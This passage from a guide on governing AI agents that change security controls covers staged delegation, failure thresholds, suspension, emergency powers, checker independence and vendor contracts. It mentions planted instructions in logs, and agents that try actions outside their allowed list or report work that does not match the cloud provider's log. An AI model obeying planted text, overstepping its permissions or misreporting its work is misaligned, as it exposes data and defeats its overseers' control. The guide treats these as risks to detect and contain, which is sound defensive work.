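Attackers make past frequencies even less useful. An agent may have read harmless logs for a year because nobody had tried to plant instructions in them. A long record can justify more freedom where mistakes do little harm, but where they could do severe harm, the organization has to rely on permissions that make the harmful action impossible.

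### Earning authority and losing it

Before a trial starts, the owner should write down what counts as a failure, what failure rate she will accept, and how long a change must run before it counts as clean. Otherwise it is tempting to stop counting at a flattering moment or to explain a failure away. Authority for one class of change can then grow in stages:

1. The agent proposes a change while an engineer works on the same finding separately, and the team compares the results.
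2. The agent's changes go live after approval.
3. The agent acts alone on test systems.
4. The agent acts alone on a few production systems, with a daily limit, and someone inspects a random sample afterwards.

A team shouldn't give an agent authority over one class of controls because it has done well with another. Even if the agent has made 300 good decisions about which addresses to block, the team still knows little about how well it writes access policies.

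An ordinary failure needn't end the delegation. One failure in 300 changes raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%, and the agent must reach roughly 470 changes without a second failure to bring it back below 1%. Immediate suspension is justified, however, if the agent exposes data, tries an action outside its list, or reports work that doesn't match the cloud provider's log. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend restricting an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. The agent should return to stage 2 when it gets a new model, and it should stop acting alone while monitoring is down.

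Suspending an agent takes more than switching it off, because changes already approved may still be queued. The organization should stop the deployment software from releasing the agent's changes, revoke its credentials, end its running sessions, and then look for half-finished work. For example, a database that the agent was moving between security groups may still be exposed. Staff should practise these steps, because an untested procedure may not work.

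*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), from NIST and the US agencies for signals intelligence (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity (CISA), gives similar advice for the most capable agents. Its ten voluntary practices include shutting down unwanted activity, and verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes. They are mainly for organisations that train or test such agents, but may also apply to organisations that deploy them.

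National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the agencies' definition of a "control incident" excludes cases where an agent acts on a planted instruction, because an outsider directed the action. The shop's suspension rules should cover both control incidents and planted instructions, since the database is equally exposed either way.

### Emergency powers

During an attack at 3 a.m., the engineer on call might reasonably let the agent do more than usual. The organization should decide in advance what extra powers to allow. For example, it could let a named person authorize the agent, for four hours, to isolate any web server and block any outside address that isn't protected. These powers should only restrict access and should expire automatically, and extending them should require a second person's approval.

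The rules an agent makes stay in force after its extra authority expires. Removing all of them automatically could let the attacker back in, while keeping them forever could lock out customers. Blocks on outside addresses could expire after a day, and closed ports could stay closed until their owner decides to reopen them.

DORA's supplementary regulation also requires financial firms to have procedures for documenting, reassessing and approving emergency changes after making them. Regulation 2024/2690 requires the businesses it covers to record the result of an emergency change and explain why they couldn't follow the normal procedure. An organisation that declares an emergency every week has probably defined its ordinary classes of change too narrowly.

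### Author, checker, approver and owner

The agent writes a production change, ordinary software checks it, and the database's owner approves it. The engineer who requested the change also counts as an author, so she shouldn't approve it, even if the agent wrote every line.

A second agent can help check the first one's work, but it may miss the same mistakes. Two checkers that each catch half of all mistakes will together catch 75% if their misses are independent, but only 50% if they always miss the same ones. Two agents that run on the same model and read the same 30 days of logs would both miss a year-end job that didn't run in that period. A checker that reads the organisation's schedules instead might find it.

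Work that passes between agents also needs limits at each handover. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that authority should shrink at every step. If an engineer asks a planning agent for a change and the planner passes the work to a second agent, the second agent may do only what all three may do:

authority = engineer's ∩ planner's ∩ second agent's

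The second agent then can't use any of the engineer's rights that it doesn't hold itself. Besides allowing or refusing an action, Tallam's software can pause it, send it to a person, narrow it, modify it, defer it or roll it back. The rule on shrinking authority held in every trial of the core software, and decisions took only microseconds, but Tallam hasn't yet tested the full system with live agents.

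The record should let someone reconstruct a decision a year later. In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky proposes recording the agent, the scope of its authority, the person who decided, the version of the request they saw and their decision. For a firewall change, the organization should add the model's version, the results of the checks and the rules in force after the change. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents' logs are long and repetitive, so a one-page record with links to the logs will probably be more useful than the logs alone.

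Each class of delegated change should have one accountable owner above these roles. The Australian Signals Directorate says that accountability should stay with people, but naming an owner achieves little unless that person has the power to suspend the agent, time to read the samples, and a say in the agent's permissions. For changes to the orders database, the natural choice is the manager responsible for the database, while the head of security answers for the agent itself. If both roles fall to whoever is on call, nobody is likely to notice a slow decline in the agent's work.

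### Customer, vendor and cloud provider

The shop may rent its agent from one company, which uses another company's model to change settings at a third. Each of them controls something that the others can't:

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | The agent's permissions, the delegation table and the approvals | Which changes it delegated, and to what |
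| The agent's vendor | The model, instructions, tools and default settings | Faults in the product, and notice before it changes the model |
| The cloud provider | The software that enforces rules and policies, and its logs | Enforcing the rules as written and recording each change |

In practice, most of the responsibility stays with the customer. A cloud provider enforces the rules a customer sets, even bad ones. Under DORA, a financial firm remains fully responsible for its obligations when it buys in technology services. After the Cost Explorer interruption, Amazon blamed its own staff's access controls rather than its AI tool, and an outside customer can expect a similar response.

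The customer should therefore settle the difficult points before signing the contract. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests asking vendors who is accountable when the AI makes an error, how customers can disable it, and whether they can reconstruct its decisions after an incident. It also advises testing a tool in the organisation's own environment rather than relying only on vendors' claims and demonstrations. The contract should also let the customer keep the old model for a while after an upgrade, so that the customer can test the new one before the agent acts alone again.

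The point customers can most easily overlook is who holds the evidence. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, notes that when a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor holds the record of what the agent did, while the customer holds the audit logs. The shop's logs would show that a rule changed at 02:10, but the text that led the agent to change it might exist only on the vendor's servers. Parnes is an executive at a security vendor, but the gap is real. The contract should give the shop a copy of the agent's record as the agent works, because after an incident the vendor may have deleted it or have legal reasons to withhold it.
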